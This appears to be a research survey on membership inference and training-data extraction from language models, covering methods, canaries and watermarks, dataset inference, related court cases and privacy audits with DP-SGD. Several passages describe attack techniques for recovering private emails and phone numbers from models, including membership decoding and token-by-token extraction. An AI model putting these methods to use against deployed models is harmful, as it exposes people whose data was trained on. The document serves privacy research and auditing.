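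Hayes and colleagues checked for texts like the blog post in their large study of LiRA. They used a model with 140 million parameters, trained in one pass over about 7 million texts. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability of the next 50.

For most of the 1,000 texts, that probability was around 10<sup>-44</sup> or lower. The easiest member to extract had a probability of about 0.0067, so an attacker would need around 340 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it. An earlier version of the paper gave 230,000 tries, which was too high by a factor of nearly 700. The negative logarithm of the probability is about 5, and treating it as a base-10 logarithm would give 230,000. The later version gives the probability as 0.0067, which is exp(−5), so the logarithm is natural.

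The correction weakens the example a little. A probability of 0.0067 (0.67%) is above the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used to call a book passage extracted, so at least one of the texts was extractable by that standard. Nearly all the others could not be extracted by any standard, and the correction does not change the main finding that a text can rank among the most detectable members and still be practically impossible to extract.

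Hayes and colleagues go further and report no correlation between the two kinds of exposure. Their test can't establish this for texts in general, because it includes only the texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members. Very little text can be extracted anyway from a model this small after one pass over its data. The counterfactual memorisation experiments are better evidence that LiRA can miss extractable texts, like the licence in the table, because documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores in those experiments.

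In the same study, the members that LiRA identified most reliably were often longer than average, as extractable texts are. But they also tended to contain distinctive words and characters outside the model's vocabulary, which are signs of rare content. The easiest text to extract is mostly repeated content, so the two attacks probably favour different parts of the training data.

Maricato compared membership and extraction on larger models, using only text sampled from them. To test membership, Maricato gave Pythia models the first 64 tokens of a document and sampled up to 32 continuations. One measure was how much of the true continuation appeared in any of them. Adding it to the blind classifier raised the AUC by only 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.024). A second measure was how similar the samples were to each other, on the idea that a model repeatedly produces a continuation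 it has memorised. It added 0.001 to the AUC. The intervals are consistent with a small real effect, but not with one large enough for a useful general test.

To test extraction, Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile's training data, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number, and prompted the model with the text immediately before the address or number. The attack succeeded if any of 32 samples contained the exact address or number. A success counted only if the model did not also produce the same address or number after an unrelated prompt. Pythia 6.9B reproduced the address or number in 83 of the documents (16.6%), with a rate of 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. The overall rate for the smallest model tested, with 410 million parameters, was 5.6%.

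Sampling exposed private details in one in six documents, but on average it did not help distinguish members from non-members. The two results come from different sets of documents, and the attacker in the second experiment knew exactly where to look. All 500 documents in that experiment were members, so its false-positive rate cannot be measured.

An extracted address is much weaker evidence that a particular message was in the training data than Maricato claims. Maricato treats each success as a leak from that specific document, on the grounds that nobody could produce a non-member's address by chance. The unrelated prompt rules out addresses that the model writes in any context, but a model could work out an address from a name and a company mentioned just before it. A person's address may also appear in hundreds of other messages, and a leaked address is bad for its owner whichever message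 the model learned it from.

### Membership information helps extraction, but the reverse is harder

A perfect membership test would make extraction easy. Suppose the test accepts any opening of a training text as a member. An attacker with the first few words could try every possible next token, keep the one the test accepts, and repeat. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering 50 tokens would take at most 1.6 million queries if only one continuation is in the data. Guessing all 50 tokens at once would mean choosing among 32,000<sup>50</sup> possibilities.

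An extraction method would not provide a general membership test even if it recovered every passage a model had memorised, because it could not identify the training texts that the model had not memorised. A general membership test is harder to build than an extraction method, which is a reason not to expect one as a by-product of extraction.

Real membership tests make too many errors for the token-by-token attack to work well on long passages. If a test picked the right token 95% of the time, it would get 10 tokens in a row right about 60% of the time, and 50 in a row about 8% of the time. The attack is more promising on fine-tuned models, where membership is easier to detect. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* describes using strong membership attacks to recover more than half of the training set from fine-tuned models.

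In ordinary pre-trained models, membership scores have so far improved extraction only slightly. In the GPT-Neo experiment, the researchers also used the scores to choose among the 20 candidate continuations. Picking the most probable candidate was right for 50.8% of the sequences, and the best alternative score raised this to 51.3%. The gain was no larger for any of the seven other models tested, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters. Generating more candidates helped at first but made little difference beyond about 20. A score can pick the true continuation only if it is among the candidates, and when it is, it usually seems to be the most probable one already.

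Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, therefore use the membership information earlier, while the model is still generating text. They observe that greedy decoding can diverge from a memorised passage after a single wrong token. In their example, a model trained on the sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789" is given everything up to "456" and writes "666". When it is given the 7 as well, it completes the number correctly.

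To measure this, they give the model the true text up to each position in the continuation and count how often its first choice is not the correct next token. They call a continuation of *n* tokens with *k* such errors a *k*/*n*-correction. One of Alice's last three digits needs correction. Verbatim extraction is the case where *k* is zero.

**Membership decoding** selects the next token by finding the one whose probability under the target model is highest relative to its probability under a reference model. Suppose the target gives "the" a probability of 0.40 and "Thornbury" 0.35, while the reference model gives them 0.45 and 0.001. Greedy decoding selects "the", but membership decoding selects "Thornbury", because only training on this text, or on something close to it, is likely to explain why the target assigns such a high probability to a rare name.

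Chen and Shokri recovered some 10-token continuations that greedy decoding misses by one or two tokens. Continuations that are longer or have more errors are harder to recover. The attacker also needs the true text before the continuation (more than 100 tokens of it in their experiments), the probabilities of the model's top tokens, and a reference model that divides text into the same tokens. The method therefore completes a text whose opening the attacker already knows was in the training data.

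Reportedly, about 90% of training sequences are partly memorised, but this does not show that extraction could eventually reach almost all of them. A fluent model gets several of the next ten tokens right in many texts it has never seen, because English is predictable. Counting the model's wrong first choices doesn't separate these predictable tokens from memorised ones, so most of the 90% may have little to do with memorisation. Finding out would require a comparison with similar texts that were not in the training data.

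### Can better prompts and scores close the gap?

The calculation at the start of this section used a crude test, with one prompt, one output and an exact match, so extraction's low coverage may be due to the test. Measuring how likely the model is to produce each passage would detect those that greedy decoding narrowly misses, and other prompts might extract more.

Probabilities do help. Cooper and colleagues also measured the probability OLMo 2 32B assigned to each continuation, and used the matched controls to set thresholds. The table applies Bayes' rule to their results, starting from a 50% chance of membership. For the two probability tests, the share of members found is their published estimate plus the false-positive rate.

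| Test | Members found | False-positive rate | Chance of membership after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output matches 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 95% | 49.8% |
| Probability above a strict threshold | 2.74% | 0.1% | 96% | 49.3% |
| Probability above a looser threshold | 12.4% | 1% | 93% | 47.0% |

The loosest test finds almost 17 times as many members as the greedy one, and its positive answers are nearly as reliable when half the texts are members. A negative answer still lowers the estimated probability of membership by only three percentage points. The AUC of the yes-or-no answers rises from 0.504 to about 0.557.

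A tester already has the complete text and doesn't need the model to write it. If the tester can also see the model's probabilities, sampling adds nothing, because the probability of a continuation includes everything that any number of samples from the same prompt could reveal about it. Lowering the extraction threshold until the test covers ordinary members of the training set turns it into a loss-based membership test, which researchers have studied at length. Even LiRA stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under normal training conditions, so a better method of using the same probabilities is unlikely to work for most texts.

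A different prompt could extract text that an earlier one missed. Longer prompts recovered far more of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, so some failures do come from the prompt, and More and colleagues extracted additional sequences by combining prompts, model sizes or checkpoints. Neither result included a matching test on non-members. Maricato varied prompt length and found that longer prompts increased recovery for both members and non-members. The gap between them was widest at about 32 tokens and then narrowed.

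Trying many prompts also raises the false-positive rate. If one prompt gives a false positive 0.04% of the time, ten prompts can give one up to 0.4% of the time when any success counts. Suppose the extra prompts triple the share of members found, from 0.74% to 2.2%. In the worst case, a success would then raise a 50% chance of membership to only about 85%, compared with 95% for the single prompt. Running the same ten prompts on the controls would measure the actual false-positive rate, and a stricter threshold could bring it back down but would find fewer members.

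The objection is strongest for computer code. Maricato counted how often at least one of the samples recovered half or more of a document's true continuation. With Pythia 2.8B, this happened for 67% of members and 11% of non-members from GitHub, a code-sharing site. If a document has a 50% chance of being a member before the test, a success raises that chance to about 86% and a failure lowers it to about 27%. A failure is therefore real evidence against membership. But 11% is a high rate for non-members, presumably because programmers copy so much from each other, so the test is still far from dependable. On Wikipedia articles, general web pages and scientific papers, the average amount recovered was almost the same for members and non-members.

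Fine-tuned models may be another exception. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* reports fine-tuning two small models on Enron emails, including 2,000 targets that each contained a phone number. Given the text before the number, Qwen 2.5 1.5B produced it correctly for 44.8% of the targets that occurred once in the fine-tuning data and 94.4% of those that occurred five times. The figures for Llama 3.2 1B were 33.5% and 73.6%.

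Suppose Qwen fails to produce the phone number from an email that would have occurred five times in the fine-tuning data if it had been included. If a model never produced numbers from emails it had not trained on, this failure would lower a 50% chance of membership to about 5%. But the researchers report no test on emails they left out. A model might still produce numbers from those emails, because the Enron emails have been public for years and both models may have seen some of the numbers before fine-tuning. The same number can also appear under many messages from one person. The high extraction rates show that fine-tuning on private messages is risky, but without the rate for left-out emails, they can't show how well a failure would rule out any one message.

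## How can the owner of a text prove that it was used for training?

If a model can reproduce a novel chapter by chapter, its author hardly needs more proof that the model was trained on it. Most authors are like Joseph Finder, whose thriller *Killer Instinct* was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, but almost no passage stands out as memorized. They would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as a slightly low loss on their text, and show that a model trained without the text would be very unlikely to produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test, however good, can show this for a commercial model.

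### Why a membership test is not proof

To pin down what an accusation means, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer has collected a text *x* and then flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The owner claims that the text stayed in. The false-positive rate is the chance of an accusation if it did not:

$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\text{the test accuses } f \text{ of training on } x\right]$$

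Here *D*<sub>0</sub> is the developer's dataset without *x*, and *f* is a model trained on it. Estimating this probability requires training many such models, which an outsider can't do, for the same reasons that make LiRA impractical on commercial models.

Running the test on other texts that are certainly non-members does not show how often it would wrongly flag *x* as a member. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a model that never saw *x* has a loss of 0 or 1 on it with equal probability, depending on randomness in training. Its loss on every other new text is 1. A test that flags a text as a member whenever the loss is below 0.5 makes no mistakes on the other texts, but it wrongly flags *x* for half of all models that never saw it.

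An owner could instead treat *x* as a random draw from a group of comparable texts and check how it ranks among them. This works only if the texts are comparable, and Zhang and colleagues reject the three usual ways of finding such a group.

Texts written after the training cutoff are the easiest non-members to find, but they differ from older texts in topic and style. This difference made the early benchmarks misleading.

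Texts from just before and just after a model's training cutoff are more alike than texts written further apart. One proposal compared papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in the month before OpenLLaMA's cutoff of February 2023 with papers from the month after. This method helps only owners who published something just before the cutoff, and it assumes that the developer collected every source right up to that date. If the developer had downloaded the papers in 2022, none of the papers being tested would be in the training data, even though thousands of older ones were. Recent texts have also had little time to spread across the web, so a model is less likely to have memorised them. The official cutoff may also be unreliable, since OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include later material.

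A newspaper could avoid the problem of dates by comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts. The final version is usually more polished, though, so a model might assign it a higher probability even without having been trained on it. Even if the versions were equally polished, publishing one of them would affect the text of other web pages, which the model may have been trained on instead.

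Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone* was just as likely to be published. Even then, a manuscript with the other name would not be a fair control. If a developer removed every excerpt from the novels before training, the remaining data would still include encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter, and nothing about Leo Osborne. The model would therefore predict the published version better, and the test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the book. A fair comparison would need a second model, trained on a web where everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

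Few books have had an effect like that. Publishing a post on an obscure blog may have almost no effect on other pages. But training on such a post also leaves very little trace, so even a tiny effect on other pages could account for the whole difference, and the owner has no way to measure that effect.

### Random strings and the rank test

Owners can avoid these problems if they add something random to a text before they publish it. A news site might give each article a nine-digit number, hidden in the page's code where only a web crawler will read it. Researchers call such a string a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas. The test has four steps:

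1. Draw a string at random from *N* equally likely ones and keep a record of the draw.
2. Publish the text with the string in it.
3. Once a model comes out, compute its loss on all *N* strings and rank them, starting with the lowest.
4. Accuse the developer only if the published string is among the top *k*.

The false-positive rate is then at most

$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{N}$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers. If the published number has one of the 1,000 lowest losses, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. Comparing it with a random sample also works but gives a weaker guarantee. If the published number has a lower loss than 9,999 others drawn at random, the rate is at most one in 10,000.

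The proof starts with any model that did not train on the string. However the model ranks the numbers, only *k* of them can hold the top *k* places. The owner drew the number independently of the model, so the chance that it is one of those *k* is at most *k*/*N*. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all the training runs that would be too expensive to repeat. The freak result in the earlier example can still occur, but it would mislead the test only if it affected the string that the owner drew.

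The owner must draw the string at random and should be able to show how and when they did so, because a number like 123456789 would rank high in almost any model, even one that was not trained on the text. The string must also not affect the rest of the web, and a meaningless string that no human reads probably won't.

The idea comes from *The Secret Sharer*, which proposed canaries as a way for developers to check their own models. In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then computed the probability of the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers. The true number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the second, 281265117. Yet the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from that prompt would not have produced the number.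 A rank test can therefore detect memorisation that a simple extraction attempt misses.

The paper reports ranks on a logarithmic scale called exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 N-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

An exposure of 10 puts the string in the top 1/1,024 of the alternatives, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies exposure to codes hidden in fine-tuning data, to detect slight memorisation that does not show in the model's output.

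Reaching a high rank is much harder in a model with a lot of training data. *The Secret Sharer* also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by training it on over a billion word sequences with random phrases mixed in. The model showed no measurable memorization of the rarest phrases, and inserting a phrase 10,000 times raised its exposure only to 10. An exposure of 10 would support an accusation at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although the phrase was still far from extractable.

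### How often must a trap be repeated?

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea with books, adding made-up text to them. They worked with the team training CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 3 trillion tokens. Two existing membership tests had AUCs of only 0.51 and 0.52 on whole books from its training data, where 0.5 is chance, so an author would have learned almost nothing from them.

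The researchers generated artificial sentences as traps and inserted one into each of several thousand public-domain books, up to 1,000 times per book. The model was trained on the books in two passes. The table gives the AUC for telling inserted traps from similar ones that the researchers left out, with Llama 2 7B as a reference model.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
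|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even the best result is far from proof. With an AUC of 0.75, about a quarter of the alternatives would on average rank above the inserted trap, but an owner who wants a false-positive rate of 1% needs the trap to rank in the top 1%. Unusual wording makes a trap easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

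In the *Hubble* experiments, 64 copies were enough for almost perfect separation. But the *Hubble* model was six times as large and was trained on a sixth as much data. The copies of each trap were also all placed in a single book, which may have made them less effective.

A thousand traps of 100 tokens add about as much text as the average book in the experiment contained, so no novelist would print them. A website can hide them from its readers, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard crawler collected a trap they had put in an invisible part of a web page. However, a developer who removes repeated strings would still delete most of the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes fuzzy traps, in which each copy differs slightly from the others. Small differences barely weakened memorisation in the earlier mosaic-memory experiments.

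### Watermarks spread over many documents

An owner with many documents can put the same random string into all of them. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, use another form of the rank test, comparing the model's loss on the published string with its losses on many other random strings. In their small models, more documents strengthened the signal up to about 200, when the model predicted the string so well that its loss could hardly fall further. Longer strings also helped, because the loss is an average over tokens and so varies less between long random strings, which makes an unusually low value easier to recognise.

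They also found a natural experiment in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data include programming posts that contain cryptographic hashes, practically random strings of letters and digits. Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times were reliably detectable at a false-positive rate of 5%. One 128-character hash with only 12 occurrences had a loss ten standard deviations below the average for random strings. Two other hashes occurred far more often but gave a weak signal, because nearly all their occurrences were in one document. A site with thousands of pages could easily include 90 copies, but a 5% chance of a false accusation is too high for most purposes. The longer hashes show that a much lower rate is possible.

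Developers can filter out strings that look like gibberish. Wei and colleagues tried a less conspicuous watermark that replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, chosen at random for each word. The text looks the same to readers but gives the model different tokens. The watermark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters, and it became weaker when several owners used it independently. A developer would erase it by converting the lookalikes back to ordinary letters.

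In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead add plausible passages about something that doesn't exist. Such passages are harder to filter out, and the method is also meant for models that don't give outsiders token probabilities. But a newspaper can hardly print invented facts, and if other sites repeat them, a model could learn them without training on the newspaper's text.

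A text can also be watermarked through its choice of words. In a common scheme, a language model writes or rewrites the text, slightly favouring tokens on a "green" list over those on a "red" list. The lists are redrawn at each step using a secret key and the preceding tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that fine-tuning on such text leaves traces that the holder of the key can detect, whereas the use of text without a watermark is hard to detect in realistic conditions. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a *p*-value below 10<sup>-5</sup> when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. A company's chatbot answers could realistically make up that share if a rival copied them for fine-tuning, but an author's work could not do so in pre-training, where 5% of CroissantLLM's data would be 150 billion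 tokens.

### Pooling weak signals over many texts

None of these methods work for texts that have already been published. For those, *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing a whole collection at once, because a signal too weak to classify one text may still show up in an average over many.

Suppose that training on a text shifts its membership score by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a single text this is almost useless, with an AUC of 0.53. If the owner compares the average of *n* suspect texts with that of *n* controls, the standard error of the difference, in standard deviations, is

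$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 100 texts on each side, the standard error is 0.14, which is larger than the shift. With 1,000 on each side, it is 0.045, so the shift is 2.2 standard errors and the *p*-value is about 1.3%.

Maini and colleagues combine 52 membership scores, using weights fitted to the data. The owner supplies the suspect texts and, as controls, comparable texts that the developer can't have seen, and splits both sets in half. A linear formula is fitted to the first halves so that the combined score separates suspect texts from controls. A *t*-test then checks whether the formula also separates the second halves, so that chance differences in the first halves don't count as evidence.

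On the Pythia models, the method detected all 20 parts of the Pile at a *p*-value threshold of 0.1, using 1,000 texts from each. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. The method raised no false alarms when both sets consisted of non-members. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, but the method combines the *p*-values from ten random splits so that the final one is low only if all ten are very low.

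The weakness of dataset inference lies in its controls, because averaging over 1,000 texts amplifies every difference between them and the suspect texts, whether or not it comes from training. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, using 1,400 posts by a single blogger. They shuffled the posts, fine-tuned a model on some of them, and ran dataset inference on posts that the model had never seen, with other unseen posts as controls. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the suspect posts, with *p*-values of 0.002 or less.

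Random shuffling failed to prevent this because each post has its own subject. The researchers took 5 to 25 passages from every post, and passages from the same post resemble each other, so the test had much less independent evidence than the number of passages suggests. The difference between the two sets was small enough to escape notice, since a classifier given only the text had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59. A dishonest owner could also choose mismatched controls on purpose.

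Zhao and colleagues replace the missing controls with synthetic ones. They cut an author's texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a language model on some of them. The model then generates a new ending for each remaining passage from its beginning. The real endings form the suspect set, with the generated endings as controls. A text classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, with an AUC of 0.52. When the controls were GPT-4 paraphrases instead, the AUC was 0.99.

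To allow for the remaining difference, they train two classifiers to tell real endings from synthetic ones. One sees only the text, and the other also sees the suspect model's membership scores. The result counts as evidence of training only if the second classifier does better than the first. For the blogger, adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 on posts in the training data (*p* = 0.01) and from 0.538 to 0.539 on the others (*p* = 0.13). With a *p*-value threshold of 0.05, the method also gave the right answer for all 16 parts of the Pile that they report, although four of the 16 non-member sets came close to the threshold, with *p*-values between 0.06 and 0.09.

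This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't fully answer the objection by Zhang and colleagues. If other websites quote or discuss an article, a model trained on those sites may assign higher probability to the article's real endings even if it wasn't trained on the article itself. The suspect model may also be better than a small text classifier at recognising human writing, in which case its scores would help even if it had not been trained on the author's texts.

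Other variants work with restricted access to the model. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) needs only a model's output, not its probabilities. It fine-tunes the model on part of the collection and measures how much its answers on the rest change. They change more if the model had already trained on the collection. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works without probabilities, if the developer used at least half of the collection. Neither method produces the missing model that was trained without the texts. *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores of mismatched non-members to estimate how matched ones would have scored. But it is for auditors who already have a set of known members, and an owner has yet to prove that any of the texts are members.

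An owner who plans ahead can have many texts and random controls too. In the method of Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, a language model rewrites every document several times, each time with a different watermark key. The owner publishes one randomly chosen version and keeps the others private. For document *i*, the comparison is

$$d_i=\text{perplexity(public version)}-\text{average perplexity(private versions)}$$

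If the model has not trained on the public versions, these differences should average about zero. A *t*-test checks whether the average is below zero. Comparing versions of the same document removes the differences in subject that spoiled the blog experiment.

Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens, which included the public version of each of four test sets once. The table compares the *p*-values with those of dataset inference, which used other questions from the same test sets as controls.

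| Test set | Dataset inference | STAMP |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| ARC-C | 0.53 | 0.0003 |
| MMLU | 0.03 | 0.0007 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.000007 |

Ordinary membership tests on single questions did no better than chance. STAMP also detected 44 posts from a newsletter (*p* = 0.002), and none of its 12 checks on texts outside the training data gave a *p*-value below 0.07. The experiment favoured detection in one respect, because the texts came at the very end of training and the model had little time to forget them.

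The drawback is that a machine rewrites everything the owner publishes. Researchers who judged rewritten abstracts of their own papers found 28 of the 40 acceptable or better and wanted at least minor edits to the other 12. Rewriting may suit exam questions or abstracts, but few novelists would agree to it.

### What courts have made of extracted text

Plaintiffs so far have mostly relied on extraction, which Zhang and colleagues accept as sound evidence, along with canaries and watermarks. In the lawsuit that *The New York Times* filed against Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, key evidence is that ChatGPT can reproduce long passages from old articles. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that in 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claim that the models' outputs were substantially similar to the newspaper's work. The ruling lets the claim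 proceed but does not establish how the models came to produce the text.

Some plaintiffs have offered much weaker evidence. In one suit, authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. Zhang and colleagues object that a model could learn to do this from a book's encyclopedia entry alone.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court concluded from ChatGPT's output of copyrighted song lyrics that the model itself contained a copy of them. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also in 2025, the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not itself a copy of Getty's photographs. American courts have not yet decided whether a model can contain a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only if someone can extract the work without much difficulty. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these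 cases, including Meta.

Such a rule would treat works differently depending on how well a model memorised them, even if the model's developer trained on all of them. Under it, Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, because it can reproduce hardly any of the latter.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the fact that Meta's model reproduced little of the books did not decide whether Meta had trained on them. Lemley and Cooper note that defendants in the American cases about training concede that the works were in their data and argue that the law permits the use. Kadrey therefore did not have to prove membership from the model's behaviour. He would have struggled to do so, because so little of his novel could be extracted.

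## What should a privacy audit measure when only some samples leak?

A company that trains a model on customers' emails needs to know how much the model could reveal about anyone in the data. To find out, it can run a privacy audit, in which it attacks its own model, usually with a membership test, and reports how often the attack succeeds. When only a few samples leak, the result depends heavily on how the auditor averages the successes.

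Suppose a model has a million training samples, leaks ten of them completely and reveals nothing about the rest. The best possible test ranks those ten above every non-member and orders everything else at random. Its AUC is

$$0.00001\times 1+0.99999\times 0.5=0.500005$$

No realistic audit could tell this from 0.5, yet ten people have lost their privacy entirely.

This is why Carlini and colleagues prefer to measure the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a loss threshold had an accuracy of 59.4%, and an older attack that concentrates on outliers had 53.5%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the outlier attack found 2.2% of the members and the loss threshold found essentially none. LiRA, the attack their paper introduced, found 8.4%. More than half of an AUC score comes from false-positive rates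 above 50%, which are useless to an attacker.

But this measure still averages over members. In the example with ten leaked samples, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is 0.101%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

### Auditing the most exposed samples

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It announces whether one particular person's record is in the training data and reveals nothing else. On a dataset *D*, any attack on it satisfies

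$$\text{TPR}\le\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}$$

so the defence looks better as the dataset grows, although that one person never has any privacy.

Leakage from real data can be nearly as uneven. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the images, and measured LiRA's success on each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found about 4% of members on average, but for the most exposed image it succeeded against 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed images had wrong labels (people labelled "truck"), were ambiguous, or showed something unusual, such as a ship on land.

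Hardly anyone can train 20,000 models for an audit. The researchers therefore made 500 canaries by giving images random wrong labels. They used only 64 models for this audit, and included each canary in the training data of half of them. The attack's success rate on the canaries was close to its rate on the most exposed natural image. On the 500 most exposed natural images, the rate would have been 63%, because exposure falls quickly down the ranking.

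They then tested five defences that come without a mathematical guarantee. They adapted the canaries to each defence, and adapted the attack where necessary. The table compares the results with those of DP-SGD, a training method that adds random noise. The two middle columns give the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | Standard attack, ordinary images | Adapted attack, canaries | Model accuracy |
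|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP (obscures the model's confidence) | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss (stops the training loss from falling too far) | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA (learns from models that did not see the image) | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised learning, SimCLR version | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised learning, MoCo version | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
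| DFKD (trains the final model on synthetic images) | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |

DFKD looks like the safest of the five defenses on ordinary images but is the second worst on canaries. SELENA's first stage provably reveals nothing about a sample when someone queries it on that sample alone, but the proof doesn't cover near-duplicates, which can carry a wrong label into the final model. In the experiment, each canary's near-duplicate was present only half the time, which limited the attack's success to about 50%. When the duplicates were always present, the attack was almost perfect.

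DP-SGD gave the best protection at comparable accuracy, but when Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise further to reach 91.8% accuracy, the attack found 63.2% of the canaries.

Later studies are consistent with this. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) ran worst-case evaluations of four ways of training on synthetic data, and none had a better trade-off than DP-SGD. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) showed that simple changes to attacks that reconstruct training data from a model let them recover more than standard evaluations had reported, sometimes several times as much.

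Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, objects that random canaries are probably outliers, so they make privacy look worse than it is. This criticism is fair when an audit presents canary results as typical, but the 99.9% figure comes from an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, not a planted canary. Domingo-Ferrer also argues that people can often deny being in the data, because a record that matches someone's age, job and postcode may belong to somebody else. Such a denial is less plausible when the leaked text contains a full name and phone number.

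### A guarantee for every sample

An audit can show only that at least a certain amount leaks, since a better attack might find more. Differential privacy provides a limit from the other direction. Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one sample and any set *S* of possible models,

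$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Let *D* contain the sample under test and *D′* lack it, and let *S* be all the models for which a membership test answers "member". The left side is then the test's true-positive rate for that sample, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR}+\delta$$

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most 0.74%, because *e*<sup>2</sup> is about 7.4. A positive result can raise a 50% probability of membership to at most 88%, and a 1% probability to at most 6.9%. These limits hold for every sample, however unusual, and for every attack, including future ones.

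DP-SGD achieves this by changing each training step. The developer computes a separate update for every sample in the batch, shrinks any update above a fixed size, sums the updates and adds random noise. The size limit stops any one sample from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

A large ε gives little or no protection against membership tests. At ε = 8, the bound on the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is 298%, which rules out nothing. Stock and colleagues show that a model trained with a large ε can still protect a rare secret from extraction. If every ten-digit phone number is equally likely, an attacker's first guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. With ε = 8 and δ = 0, training on the number can raise this to at most about one in 3.4 million. The attacker would still need millions of guesses, even though someone who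 already knows the number might be able to tell that it was in the data. Their own analysis uses a stricter version of differential privacy to obtain better bounds.

DP-SGD can also protect training data much better than its formal guarantee implies. Both DP-SGD models in the table had an ε in the thousands or higher, which gives no meaningful formal guarantee, yet they leaked far less than the models with other defences.

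### VaultGemma

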